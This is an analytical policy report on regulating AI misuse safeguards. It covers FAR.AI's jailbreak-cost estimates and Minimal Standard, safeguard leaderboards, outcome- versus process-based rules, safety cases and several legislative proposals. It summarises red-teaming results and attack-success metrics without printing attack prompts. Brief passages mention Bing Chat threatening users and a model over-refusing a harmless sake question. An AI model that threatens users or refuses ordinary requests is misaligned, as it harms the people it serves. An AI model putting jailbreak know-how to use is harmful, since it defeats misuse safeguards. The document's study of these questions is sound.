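The two calculations can rank domains differently. Cyber is Grok 4.5's weakest domain by average cost, at $24 per jailbreak, but its first jailbreak is estimated to cost $206, the most of the four domains in which Grok was jailbroken. The first-jailbreak estimate gives less weight to near-copies and to attacks that only just reach 75%, and either difference could explain the reversal.

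Where the team found no universal jailbreak, it could calculate only a minimum cost. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. Timm and colleagues convert this sort of limit into a cost of at least $14,200. The figure is the same for Claude, GPT, and biology on Grok and Gemini because it depends on the size of the test, so it can't be used to rank them. The true cost could be far higher, but the minimum applies only to an attacker who searches the way FAR.AI did. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models in weeks.

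The models ranked in the same order under all the assumptions that Timm and colleagues varied, but the attacker's costs changed a lot. If the attacker skips the quick screen, the median cost across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5, and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team rates safeguards as weak below $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. In the cyber domain, Gemini's cost rises from $581 to about $6,200, so its safeguards change from moderate to strong although the model is the same. The stable ranking is good enough for finding the weakest models, but a law that required a cost of at least $5,000 would first have to specify how the hypothetical attacker works.

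The prices also don't show whether the attacker gets correct answers, because FAR.AI checked that responses were detailed and relevant but not that they were accurate. Gleave mentioned research from ETH Zurich in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy on maths questions by up to 92%, but also newer work by Anthropic researchers that found almost no loss in recent models. Given the newer result, it is unwise to assume that a jailbroken model's answers will be useless.

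### A floor, not a certificate

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get dangerous help in the five domains. FAR.AI set the standard at a level developers can already reach. The necessary defences are public, at least two companies use them, and the models that did best came after more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

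FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because it covers only misuse in five domains and excludes adaptive attacks, which can be much stronger. But a model that fails it is easy to break with methods that competing models already block.

The 75% threshold also makes the standard more lenient than it may appear. An attack that worked on 50 of the 72 requests in a domain would not count as a universal jailbreak, though its success rate would be 69%. If Tern's country set a pass mark of 5%, a model could meet the Minimal Standard and still fail that test by a wide margin. Universal jailbreaks matter because they spare an attacker from finding a new trick for every question. But Gleave concedes that testers may pay too much attention to them, since a narrow jailbreak that reveals one key step in making a weapon could do great harm.

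Unlike China's standard, FAR.AI's test sets no limit on over-refusal. This matters in practice because developers can strengthen safeguards by blocking anything close to a dangerous subject. Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the service treated it as a biology question and switched to an older model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests, including under attack, and on answering harmless ones.

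FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard of the AI systems they buy, use it to decide which models and domains to spend their limited testing budgets on, or treat it as a reference point in international talks. A purchasing requirement would be outcome-based, but a model that failed it could still be sold to other buyers. None of these uses would make the standard a legal requirement for the whole market. Gleave came closer to suggesting one in the interview, where he thought it plausible that the United States and China could enforce common safety standards by making access to each other's markets depend on them.

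### Results since July

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as developers release new models, but its July figures already describe an older generation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models, including newer ones. It tests their safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, that chance is 5.7% in the chemical test and 6.2% in the biological one. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% in the chemical test. The gap between the two companies is much smaller than in July, but Gray Swan uses different attacks and a different measure, so the figures don't show how much Google has improved.

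F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, provides a better sign of change because it used the same index throughout. In July, it found that the latest models from different developers had become similar in capability but not in security (F5 Labs, 2026). Its security scores ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. In a later edition of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 scored 93.31 and came third. If the scores are sound, Grok's developer went from the bottom of the list to near the top in a few months, which fits FAR.AI's claim that the weaknesses it found were fixable. Publishing the scores may not have caused the improvement, since the developer could already have planned the work.

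### New Zealand's leaky buildings

Outcome-based rules have a mixed record outside AI. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warned against treating them as a panacea and urged governments to examine closely how they would enforce them. Coglianese found that almost everyone praised such rules, but for reasons that were "largely theoretical and conjectural", and that researchers had produced little evidence about how well they worked. Process-based rules need the same scrutiny, as Coglianese (2017) made clear in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, so these doubts are not an argument for them.

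New Zealand's building code is a well-known failure that led to leaking homes across the country. Until the early 1990s, the country told builders in detail what to do. A new code, in force from 1 January 1993, set the performance that a building had to achieve and left the methods open. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government hoped this would make the industry more innovative and efficient. Builders began to use untreated timber frames and new types of cladding that other countries had approved but that did not suit New Zealand's wet climate. Many builders had never worked with the materials, and local councils did not supervise them properly, the NZ Herald reports.

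Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) cite an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the resulting liability, and note that many people regard the affair as an example of how not to do performance-based regulation. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* reports other estimates as high as NZ$33 billion, or 18% of the country's annual output. The highest assumes that 110,000 homes would cost an average of $300,000 each to repair or replace.

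Supporters of a pass mark for AI can answer much of this. Coglianese points out that performance-based rules vary in how specific the required outcome is, and a maximum attack success rate on a fixed suite is about as specific as a rule can be. It is also quick to check. FAR.AI ran each round of its tests within a week, whereas an inspector can't see how a new house's walls will cope with ten years of rain. New Zealand left enforcement to local authorities, and *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* describes the feedback between them as weak. A single national tester that attacked every model before release would learn about a common weakness much sooner. The EU's requirement of an "appropriate level" of robustness, which providers mostly assess for themselves, looks more like New Zealand's failed arrangement than a pass mark does.

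The cladding failure is harder to dismiss, because the cladding had passed tests. Other countries had approved it for their own conditions, and it failed in conditions those approvals did not cover. An AI model that resists every attack in a suite could fail in the same way against an attacker who tries something else. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* makes a related distinction between risk, which a regulator can estimate, and uncertainty, which it can't. FAR.AI's figures estimate the risk from known kinds of attack, but not the probability that someone will invent a better one.

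Good enforcement would reduce the problem without removing it. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that studies regulation, advises agencies that set performance standards to tell firms clearly what they must achieve, plan in advance how to test and enforce compliance, and consider large penalties where cheating is likely or costly. New Zealand responded by replacing its old regime in 2004 with one that was still performance-based but more conservative, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

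## The case for judging developers by their procedures

An attack suite covers only known dangers, so supporters of process-based rules want to regulate how developers search for new ones. Their rules would require Tern to keep looking for ways its chatbot could cause harm, act on what it found, and let outsiders inspect its records.

### Why one test may not fit every AI system

Coglianese and Crum give the fullest version of this argument, starting from the variety of AI. Some systems do a single job, such as detecting skin cancer or recommending films, while a large language model can write code, summarise research and draft letters. Developers also use different designs, data and training methods, and small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour considerably. The possible harms vary too, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep a list of more than 1,000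 risks associated with AI.

Rules for a whole class of products work when the products are fairly stable, cause similar problems and fail for reasons the regulator understands. Coglianese and Crum think AI meets none of these conditions, so they group uniform performance tests with rigid design rules.

Coglianese and Crum give a ban on using racial data to train AI as an example of a rigid rule going wrong. A model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which can correlate with race, and the ban might stop the developer from finding the problem. The example is a better argument against rules on inputs than against performance tests, since a regulator who measured the model's decisions could detect discrimination whatever data had caused it. Their objection to performance tests is that the harmful outputs can be too numerous to list, too hard to define or practically impossible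 for an outsider to monitor.

Developers also know more about their own systems than officials do. A management-based rule uses that knowledge by requiring each company to study its own model, so officials don't need to understand every model as well as its engineers do.

Some dangers are unknown even to the developer until it looks for them. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a street in Arizona at night. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, and the person meant to take over was distracted. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. That is easier to say in hindsight, but anyone writing a standard test would have needed the same foresight, without seeing how this particular company worked.

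The National Academies committee explains that disasters in complex operations often come from several small failures that combine in unexpected ways, and that the combinations differ from site to site. Until 2010, US offshore drilling rules consisted largely of narrow commands about individual risks. That year an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil. Critics said the rules had encouraged operators to work through a checklist and neglect how people and equipment interact. The government then required every operator to identify the risks of its own operations and write a plan to manage them. A chatbot's safeguards could fail in a similar way if the filter, the refusal training and the monitor each passed its own test but left a gap between them.

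A duty to keep looking for weaknesses also continues after release. If Tern's staff found a new jailbreak in March, a management-based rule could require them to deal with it immediately, even if the official attack suite contained nothing like it. Coglianese and Crum would make the duty stricter for systems that could do more harm or had already failed. The developer of such a system might have to monitor it more often, disclose more test results or get the government's approval for its plan.

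### The tests that Coglianese and Crum accept

Coglianese and Crum accept some performance tests. They think an AI system that controls a car's brakes should have to pass the same test as any other braking system. They would also allow a rule that specifies how a chatbot must respond to a request for self-harm instructions, for example by giving details of a crisis line. In both cases the task is narrow and the regulator knows what a good result looks like. They expect general-purpose models to be much harder to test because people use them in so many ways.

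Resistance to misuse falls somewhere between the two. A pass mark for refusing to help with chemical weapons would not have to cover everything a chatbot does. FAR.AI found large differences between models with only 72 requests per domain, so at least part of the problem is narrow enough to test. But nobody can list all the ways to attack a chatbot, whereas engineers can specify the conditions in which a car must stop. The argument from variety is therefore convincing against making a pass mark the only rule for AI, but less convincing against a pass mark for a few severe kinds of misuse.

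### Procedures as a source of evidence

A regulator might expect pass marks to work eventually and still want procedures first. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. By these definitions, a pass mark is substantive regulation and a duty to test is process regulation.

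Politicians often argue that they should not regulate AI until they have better evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues accept this as a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that when nobody understands a risk well, the government has more reason to adopt process rules that require developers to produce the missing information.

Without such a requirement, the public learns mainly what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the decisions that had led to them. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's email about a possible defect could help the other side in a lawsuit. If Tern's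 lawyers gave that advice, its engineers might find a serious weakness and not record it. A legal duty to document risks would make that omission a violation.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, most of which concern documentation. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, commission independent assessments, monitor the models after release and report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues expect documentation to change a company's behaviour only if outsiders examine it. Authorities would see the full documents and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could also compare a developer's records with its competitors' records, which would give each company a reason to keep up with the industry's best practice. The EU and some US states now impose several of these duties.

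One objection is that this information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues agree that it could, but only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. They consider informing such decisions the whole point of evidence-based policy.

Their argument strongly supports a duty to test. It is a weaker reason to delay a pass mark for jailbreaks, because some of the evidence now exists. They raise a relevant doubt about the quality of that evidence, citing Ren and colleagues' finding that many tests of whether AI is harmless mostly reflected how capable a model was. If an attack suite had that flaw, the most capable models would score best even if others were better defended. But Davies found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance, which suggests that jailbreak tests mostly avoid the problem.

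### Principles first, specific rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers how precise a requirement should be. "AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to evaluate every advanced model for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol is a specific rule. This distinction is separate from the one between outcomes and processes, because a law can describe either vaguely or precisely.

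Specific rules make clear what developers must do and are easier to enforce, but they can soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know which behaviour would reduce the risk, but they cost more to enforce and leave developers less certain about their obligations.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build regulators' expertise. They would allow some specific rules from the start and expect the approach to become more rule-based over time. For example, the law might first give Tern a general duty to prevent serious misuse. A few years later it might require Tern to run a named attack suite, and later still to reach a pass mark.

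This advice depends on seven assumptions:

- Risks from the most advanced AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
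- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

If some of these assumptions are wrong, Schuett and colleagues say, a more rule-based approach might be better. For jailbreaks, two of the assumptions look weaker than they did in 2024. Safety practices have matured enough for two developers' models to withstand every attack in FAR.AI's July test. Some government testers are also highly skilled. Those at the UK AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, have broken every model they tried. The assumption about incentives has held up better. One developer dismissed a severe weakness that FAR.AI had reported, which is a good reason for the close oversight that Schuett and colleagues want alongside any principle.

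### What happened when factories had to plan

Coglianese and Crum cite two studies as evidence that mandatory planning reduces risk. During the 1990s, 14 US states began to require factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan ways to reduce pollution. The first study, *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those subject to the new rules with those that were not. Plants that had to plan cut their total toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

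In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash cite an earlier presentation of the research, which found that plants under the planning rules reduced their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants elsewhere. The figure is a weight, so it doesn't show what share of their pollution the plants eliminated or how dangerous the chemicals were.

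The result is surprising because some of the rules demanded so little. Massachusetts, for example, had state-authorised planners certify the plans but didn't make firms follow them. Coglianese and Nash suggest that changes that reduce pollution sometimes save money too, but finding them takes time, and managers may not look until the law makes them. Once managers have found such a change, they have a financial reason to make it.

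Factories report their own releases and only have to report above certain thresholds, so a plant that falls just below one disappears from the data even though it still pollutes. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Plants in other states could drop out too, so this doesn't necessarily undermine Bennear's comparison, but it would exaggerate the benefit of planning if the new rules pushed more plants below the threshold. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* provides some reassurance. It used differences in when states adopted a broader group of pollution-prevention programmes, and also found strong evidence that they can affect toxic releases.

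### What happened when juice makers had to plan

The second study covers fruit and vegetable juice. *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HAACP)* (2001), a US Food and Drug Administration rule, required juice processors to do the kind of hazard planning that meat firms already had to do. The rule has applied to businesses of every size since January 2004, according to NC State's *Juice HACCP (21 CFR Part 120)*, and the law treats juice as adulterated if the processor has no plan or doesn't implement its plan correctly.

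Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, used US records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They compared the change in juice-related illness after the FDA's juice HACCP rule with the change over the same period in a group the rule did not cover, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes trends that affected both groups, such as better reporting of illness, but not other changes that affected only juice. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

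Minor and Parrett's result is direct evidence about harm, so it is more persuasive than a count of completed plans. But the juice rule also sets an outcome standard, which requires most processors to cut levels of the most resistant dangerous microbe in their juice by a factor of 100,000. Minor and Parrett measured the combined effect of the planning duty and this standard, so we can't tell from their result how much the planning achieved by itself.

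Other results are less encouraging. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories. Managers at factories that had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than managers at factories without such systems, but the two groups did not differ significantly in other areas. In a voluntary programme for metal finishers, many of the improvements had happened before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the main form of environmental protection.

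Coglianese is more confident about AI in the 2025 article, writing that a management-based approach "will always be needed". The two positions are compatible, because environmental regulators could already rely on emission limits and required technologies, whereas AI regulators have few equivalents. Even so, the earlier research does not show that planning duties work well alone.

### Why attackers make a difference

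Unlike pollution and bacteria, attackers study a company's defences. If a juice maker controls nine of ten equally important sources of contamination, it may prevent about nine in ten illnesses. But if Tern fixes nine of ten weaknesses in its chatbot, a determined attacker can keep trying until they find the tenth. The repairs still help because the search takes more time and resources, but the remaining weakness matters far more than it would in a juice factory. Studies that measure average improvement therefore probably overstate what the same effort would achieve against attackers.

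The financial incentives also differ. A factory can save money by wasting fewer chemicals, but Tern has to pay for its filters and monitors and loses customers if they block too many harmless questions. If Tern could ignore its plan, as Massachusetts firms could ignore theirs, the plan would probably achieve less than theirs did. California avoids this problem by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

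The presence of attackers also strengthens one part of the case for procedures, because a company facing a changing opponent needs to keep looking for weaknesses more than one facing a stable hazard. Coglianese and Crum mention that management-based rules already apply to security at chemical plants, where the dangers include deliberate attack. Those rules are a closer precedent than the rules for juice, though Coglianese and Crum don't estimate how well they work. In AI, the closest evidence is that developers' voluntary commitments seem to have strengthened safeguards in biology, but FAR.AI tested only four models.

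The economic model from Stavins and Miller's project suggests that management-based rules are likely to be more cost-effective than others when firms differ greatly, when the risk is hard to measure, when other rules would require the regulator to gather a lot of information, and when the extent of the risk is uncertain. AI as a whole fits this description well. Resistance to attacks that nobody has invented yet fits it very well, but resistance to known jailbreaks fits it less well because testers can measure it.

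### When a careful process produces a weak model

Suppose Tern's testers follow the company's procedures honestly for six months, recording every weakness and repairing the ones they can, and the attack success rate falls from 40% to 30%. The documents are complete and accurate, but the chatbot still gives dangerous help in 30% of the tests.

*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) summarises a study with a similar result in environmental management. British facilities with formal management systems did better at record-keeping and staff training than similar facilities without them, but had no fewer accidents and faced no fewer enforcement actions.

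Supporters of process-based rules reply that audits can expose a weak model. Coglianese and Crum recognise that some firms will "go through the motions", and think regulators or other outsiders will have to audit them and will need to know how a model was trained and how it works. Casper and colleagues would require independent assessors to report what access they had, which methods they used and what they found. An official who read such a report on Tern would see the 30% and could ask why the company considered the chatbot ready.

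Whether this works depends on what the auditor has to check. The audits Illinois will require could miss a weak model if the developer's framework is also weak. To find the weakness, an auditor would have to attack the chatbot or compare Tern's results with those of other developers. The audit would then depend on the same kind of measurement as an outcome-based rule, though the auditor could use judgement instead of a fixed pass mark.

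Incident reports could reveal problems that neither the auditor nor the developer had anticipated. Coglianese and Crum point to a system that lets people anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots to the US Federal Aviation Administration. They suggest a mandatory central system for AI, which would help companies and regulators see whether separate incidents had a common technical cause. If three developers reported the same new jailbreak in one month, the regulator could warn other developers.

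Such reports are limited when misuse is deliberate, because an attacker who gets dangerous help has no reason to tell anyone. Tern might learn about it only if its monitoring detected it. The worst harms are also rare, and a report of a mass poisoning comes too late for the victims. The National Academies committee suggests that regulators of dangerous industries collect data on near misses, which for a chatbot would include jailbreaks that worked but led to no known harm. The committee warns that such data may be too loosely related to major accidents to support an enforceable limit, but thinks they can help regulators judge whether their rules are working.

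A long period without incidents is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

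## The case for requiring both results and procedures

Supporters of combined rules want tests to catch known weaknesses and procedures to keep developers looking for unknown ones. They also argue that each kind of evidence can expose false claims in the other. If Tern's risk plan says that its filter stops nearly all requests about chemical weapons, officials can check by running an attack suite. If the chatbot does very well, the score alone would not reveal that Tern had sent officials a version with an extra filter that most customers don't get, but the company's engineering records might.

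Security rules in other US industries offer some evidence for requiring both. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares seven sets of rules that protect such things as nuclear plants, medical records and payment card data. The Department of Defense at first let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that contractors did not consistently use the required controls, and the department now makes many of them undergo outside assessments. Tests can also mislead, as they did for companies that handle card payments. These companies use automated scans to show that their networks are secure, but some scanners missed known vulnerabilities, and companies with serious weaknesses got certificates anyway.

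Several of the regimes mixed the two kinds of rule. Coglianese and Crum mention security at US chemical plants as a field for management-based regulation, but the programme also set 18 performance standards. Each high-risk plant had to write a plan for meeting them, which officials reviewed. The law behind the programme lapsed in 2023. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which kind of regime produces the best security, so the popularity of mixed rules doesn't show that they work better.

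How much a second check adds depends on whether both checks make the same mistakes. Suppose an attack suite misses 20% of unsafe models and a document review misses 40%. If the errors are unrelated, only 8% of unsafe models get past both. But if the testers and reviewers both rely on the developer's data, the reviewers might miss every model that the testers missed, and 20% would still get through. Requiring models to pass both checks also blocks more safe ones. If each check wrongly fails 5% of safe models, together they could wrongly fail almost 10%.

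### A minimum score within a wider duty

The most direct way to combine the two kinds of rule is to include a pass mark for a few severe kinds of misuse in a broader duty to manage risk. The US juice rule has this form, requiring both a hazard plan and a fixed reduction in microbes. For AI, a regulator could use FAR.AI's Minimal Standard as the pass mark or write its own.

Suppose the regulator allows an attack success rate of at most 5% for chemical weapons, and a government laboratory runs the suite. If Tern's chatbot scores 12%, Tern can't release it until the engineers fix it. If it scores 3%, Tern can release it but still has to search for new weaknesses and repair the ones it finds.

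A required test result constrains developers only if the tester has the power to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed US framework that would require every frontier model to undergo testing by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead anyway. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The framework also assumes that private assessors, most of whom don't exist yet, will do part of the work. The Institute thinks a government-run assessment could be faster, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

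### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. British regulators have required one for every offshore oil installation since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes the argument, and the regulator accepts or rejects it.

Tern's main claim might be that releasing its chatbot will not noticeably raise the risk of a mass poisoning. It could support this with the narrower claims that its safeguards defeat most attacks, its monitors spot people who keep trying, and its staff repair new weaknesses quickly. The attack success rate is evidence for the claim about safeguards, but the reviewer has to consider it together with the other two claims.

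If each attack attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If Tern reliably bans people after five attempts, the chance falls to 23%. The attack success rate is 5% in both cases, so a release judged by a pass mark would get the same result with or without the bans. A reviewer of the safety case could accept the release with the bans and reject it without them. The reviewer would also ask how easily a banned user could open another account.

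The EU's Code of Practice comes close to this design, because signatories must send the AI Office a report justifying each release. California nearly adopted something similar in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the bill as requiring developers to make a reasonable safety case.

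The weakness of a safety case is that its author wants a particular answer. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger, partly because everyone assumed that a plane with a long service record was safe. A developer that has already announced a launch date could easily make the same kind of mistake.

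One remedy for a developer's one-sided argument is to have an independent evaluator publish a critique. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that large developers publish a risk report at least every six months. Outsiders should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion from public information. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review saying whether it disagreed with any key claim. Anthropic has an interest in the details because it would have to follow these rules itself, but an evaluator free to publish objections is still a real check.

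### Publishing results without a pass mark

A government that doesn't know where to set a pass mark can still require developers to disclose their results. Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI want developers to test each model twice, once with its safeguards and once without. The test without safeguards uses a version of the model that refuses nothing. Developers might have to build that version specially, because they often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time.

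The two results answer different questions. Testing the unprotected version gives an estimate of the harm someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. Testing the protected version shows how well the safeguards work, though only against the attacks that the testers tried. Bowen and colleagues set out what follows from each combination:

| | With safeguards, the model reliably refuses | With safeguards, the model still complies |
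|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, testers find no dangerous capability | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model | May be safe to release, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| Without safeguards, testers find a dangerous capability | May be safe as a hosted model with restrictions, but not as an open-weight model | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

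Few of the company reports examined contained both results. OpenAI gave both for its o1 model. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic tested Claude's capabilities on a "low-refusal" version without saying how often that version refused. The documentation for DeepSeek-V3 contained no safety evaluation. These models date from 2024, so the reports are a poor guide to current practice, but they show how much developers left out when nobody required more.

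Under this proposal, developers would run the tests by standard methods and send detailed results to an approved government body, with a less detailed version for the public. They wouldn't be required to pass the tests, so any pressure to improve would come from customers, journalists and officials who read the results. That may not be enough for a company like the one that told FAR.AI a severe jailbreak was "not on our roadmap". Publication could also help attackers find the weakest model, which is a good reason to give some details only to the government.

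### A common standard for biological misuse

Disclosure is much more useful if companies report the same things. In 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed how they could do so for biology in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper starts from the problem that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, how they compare, or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

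The gap has already caused trouble. When Anthropic released Fable to the public in 2026, some people feared that attackers could get around its safeguards. According to *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity research group SecureBio, government officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally. SecureBio regards an earlier, more careful release by Anthropic as a success, but one that depended on a single company choosing to act responsibly.

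Under GovAI's seven recommendations, developers would report their results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often their safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and how capable the model is once they do. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that could supply some of these figures, since it scores how well models both refuse dangerous biology questions and answer safe ones.

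A separate recommendation is that companies report on each major way they offer a model, instead of once per model. Tern might sell its chatbot through a public app with every filter on, and also to business customers who can turn some filters off. An attack success rate measured on the app would be weak evidence about the business version, which a sensible attacker would try to get.

Under the remaining recommendations, developers would say how their safeguards will get stronger as a model becomes more helpful to someone making a biological weapon, and how they reassess those safeguards after new findings. They would also let vetted scientists use more capable versions with fewer restrictions, but monitor that use more closely.

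GovAI sketches how evaluators could combine results on refusals, access controls and monitoring into "safeguard levels", each adequate against a certain kind of attacker, but it does not propose a pass mark. A regulator could later turn this reporting standard into a minimum by requiring a particular level for a particular model. The levels would also cover defences that most current tests leave out, such as how a company responds after someone misuses the model.

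### Licensed private regulators

Governments could also set the outcomes and leave the methods to private regulators. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would license several competing regulators, and every developer would have to choose one. The regulators would decide what to require and how to check it, and the government would judge them by whether they achieved its outcomes. One might test Tern's chatbot every night with automated attacks, while another relied more on inspectors. Tern could switch if another regulator did the job more cheaply.

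*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a private body would set technical standards, certify developers that met them and audit them once a year. Developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

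Ball's scheme would also give the government a narrower role. A commission would license the private bodies and investigate them for negligence, but would not have broad powers to make rules. The scheme would be process-based at first, because the government would check whether a private body was competent and independent, not whether it had reduced misuse. Once there was enough data, lawmakers could make it more outcome-based by setting targets for the private bodies, such as a limit on the number of incidents involving the companies they certify.

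Competition among regulators creates a risk that developers will pick the most lenient one. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a private body's licence, which would remove the legal protection from every company it had certified. Tern would then have a reason to avoid a lax regulator, because a disaster at another company certified by the same body could lead to Tern losing its own protection. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. A commission might hesitate to use it because it would punish careful companies along with the careless one. Anthropic suggests a simpler way to guard against what it calls "evaluator shopping", which is for the government to rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

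Legal protection is the more serious disagreement. Ball thinks the threat of lawsuits is a poor way to govern general-purpose technology, because juries with no special knowledge would write the standards one case at a time. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball wants similar treatment for AI developers. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, says that complying with a federal law should not give a company immunity under state law. Ball offers compromises, such as ending the protection above $500 million in damage. That limit would matter a great deal, because regulators worry most about the largest harms.

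### Amodei's outline and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most prominent recent proposal for a combined system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. He bases it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the industry's pace.

Under the proposal described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), a company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models for risks in areas including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. If a model posed an "unacceptable risk", the government could block its release, training or internal use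 after a defined administrative process. Evaluators working inside each company would have almost the same access as employees.

The outline is closest to a wider duty that includes a minimum score, but it doesn't set the score. Somebody would still have to decide how many successful attacks make a risk unacceptable. If that were decided case by case, the result would look more like a safety case, in which the government judges all the evidence together. The embedded evaluators are the most useful addition because they could notice if a company had tested one version of a model and sold another.

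Amodei used to be more cautious about legislation. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 it had been unclear how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have created a lot of pointless compliance work. The move from transparency rules towards mandatory testing follows Schuett and colleagues' recommendation to start with general duties and make them more specific as knowledge improves.

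Critics object to both the plan's content and its source. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down.

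Karpf's objection is weaker against the November outline, which gives the government the power to block models. Amodei now says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Sacks's objection depends on which companies the law covers. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. That would exempt almost every small company. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. An exemption broad enough to satisfy Sacks could therefore give attackers access to a model that nobody is required to test.

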